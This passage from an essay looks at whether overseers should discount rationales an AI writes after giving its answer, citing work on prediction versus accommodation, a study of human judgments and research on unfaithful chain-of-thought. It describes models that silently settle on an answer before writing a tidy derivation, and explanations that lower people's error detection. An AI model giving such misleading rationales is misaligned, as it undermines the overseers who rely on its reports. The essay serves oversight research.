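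On average, people thought the predicted diagnosis somewhat more probable, though one of the two statistical tests fell just short of significance. They also rated the predicting doctor as more reliable, and this difference was clearer. But when they explained their probabilities, 29 favoured the prediction, 13 favoured the accommodation and 59 had no preference. Many of the 59 said that both doctors had the same evidence, which is roughly Mill's view. Some who preferred the accommodating doctor thought it wiser to wait for the results, and others suspected the predicting doctor of looking for confirmation.

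The experiment leaves room for doubt because the doctors reached different diagnoses and the story contained only one round of prediction, whereas Maher's predictor had called 99 tosses. Still, more than half of the participants knew the order of events and gave it no weight. Labelling a rationale "written after the answer" may therefore have little effect on an overseer who doesn't know why that could matter.

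### Whether to discount by default

A rule that overseers should discount every backward rationale could mean that they should give it little weight, leaving their confidence in the answer where it was before they read it. It could also mean that they should trust the answer less because its reasons came later, which is ordinarily a mistake. As long as right answers are at least as easy to defend as wrong ones, a rationale that passes inspection gives no reason to lower confidence below the original 70%.

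Even the milder rule would throw away sound arguments, including the proof about odd numbers and any explanation the engineer could confirm with a quick search of the code. It can also count the same fault twice. An engineer who has already marked down an unsupported premise shouldn't mark it down again because the reviewer chose it to fit the approval. The rule would also penalize a system that openly answers first but miss one that silently settles on its answer before writing out a tidy derivation.

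Forward reasoning doesn't deserve automatic trust either. It can start from a false premise or contain a slip, like the pupil's forgotten 1. The order of reasoning also doesn't reliably separate faithful accounts from unfaithful ones. The usual sign of reasoning after the fact is that a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Wan and colleagues found that this happened mostly when the model's initial belief was strong, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when it was weak. Hong and Roth found that justifications written after the answer were as useful for predicting a model's behavior as reasoning written before it.

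Syrjänen judges prediction and accommodation to be roughly equal across science as a whole, and Mortera and Thompson agree that each case should be examined individually. That is good advice for a court with weeks to spend on one defendant, but an engineer with two hundred approvals to get through by the evening can't examine each one and needs a rule that works well on average.

For that engineer, trusting the reviewer's explanation too much is a much larger error than ignoring it. Ignoring it leaves the engineer 70% confident instead of 73%. The manager's notes from before the hiring decision were 4.5 times as likely to pass if the choice was right as if it was wrong. Treating the reviewer's explanation like those notes would raise the engineer's confidence to 91%, although 27% of such changes are still unsafe.

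People seem prone to this error when checking is hard. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify AI-generated answers, and participants were worse at detecting errors when they had explanations written by a language model. They didn't say they trusted those explanations more than the original document. They may have preferred to accept an easy answer when checking it took effort. The experiment didn't vary how much time people had, so the argument about deadlines rests more on the arithmetic than on direct evidence.

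There is therefore a good case for trusting backward rationales less by default when the overseer can't check much, if the default applies only to the unchecked parts and ends when someone checks them. It should also cover reasoning that appears before the answer, unless the overseer has evidence that the answer depended on it. An engineer with time for only one thing would do better to run one of the tests than to read the explanation. Passing a single test would raise confidence from 70% to 88%.
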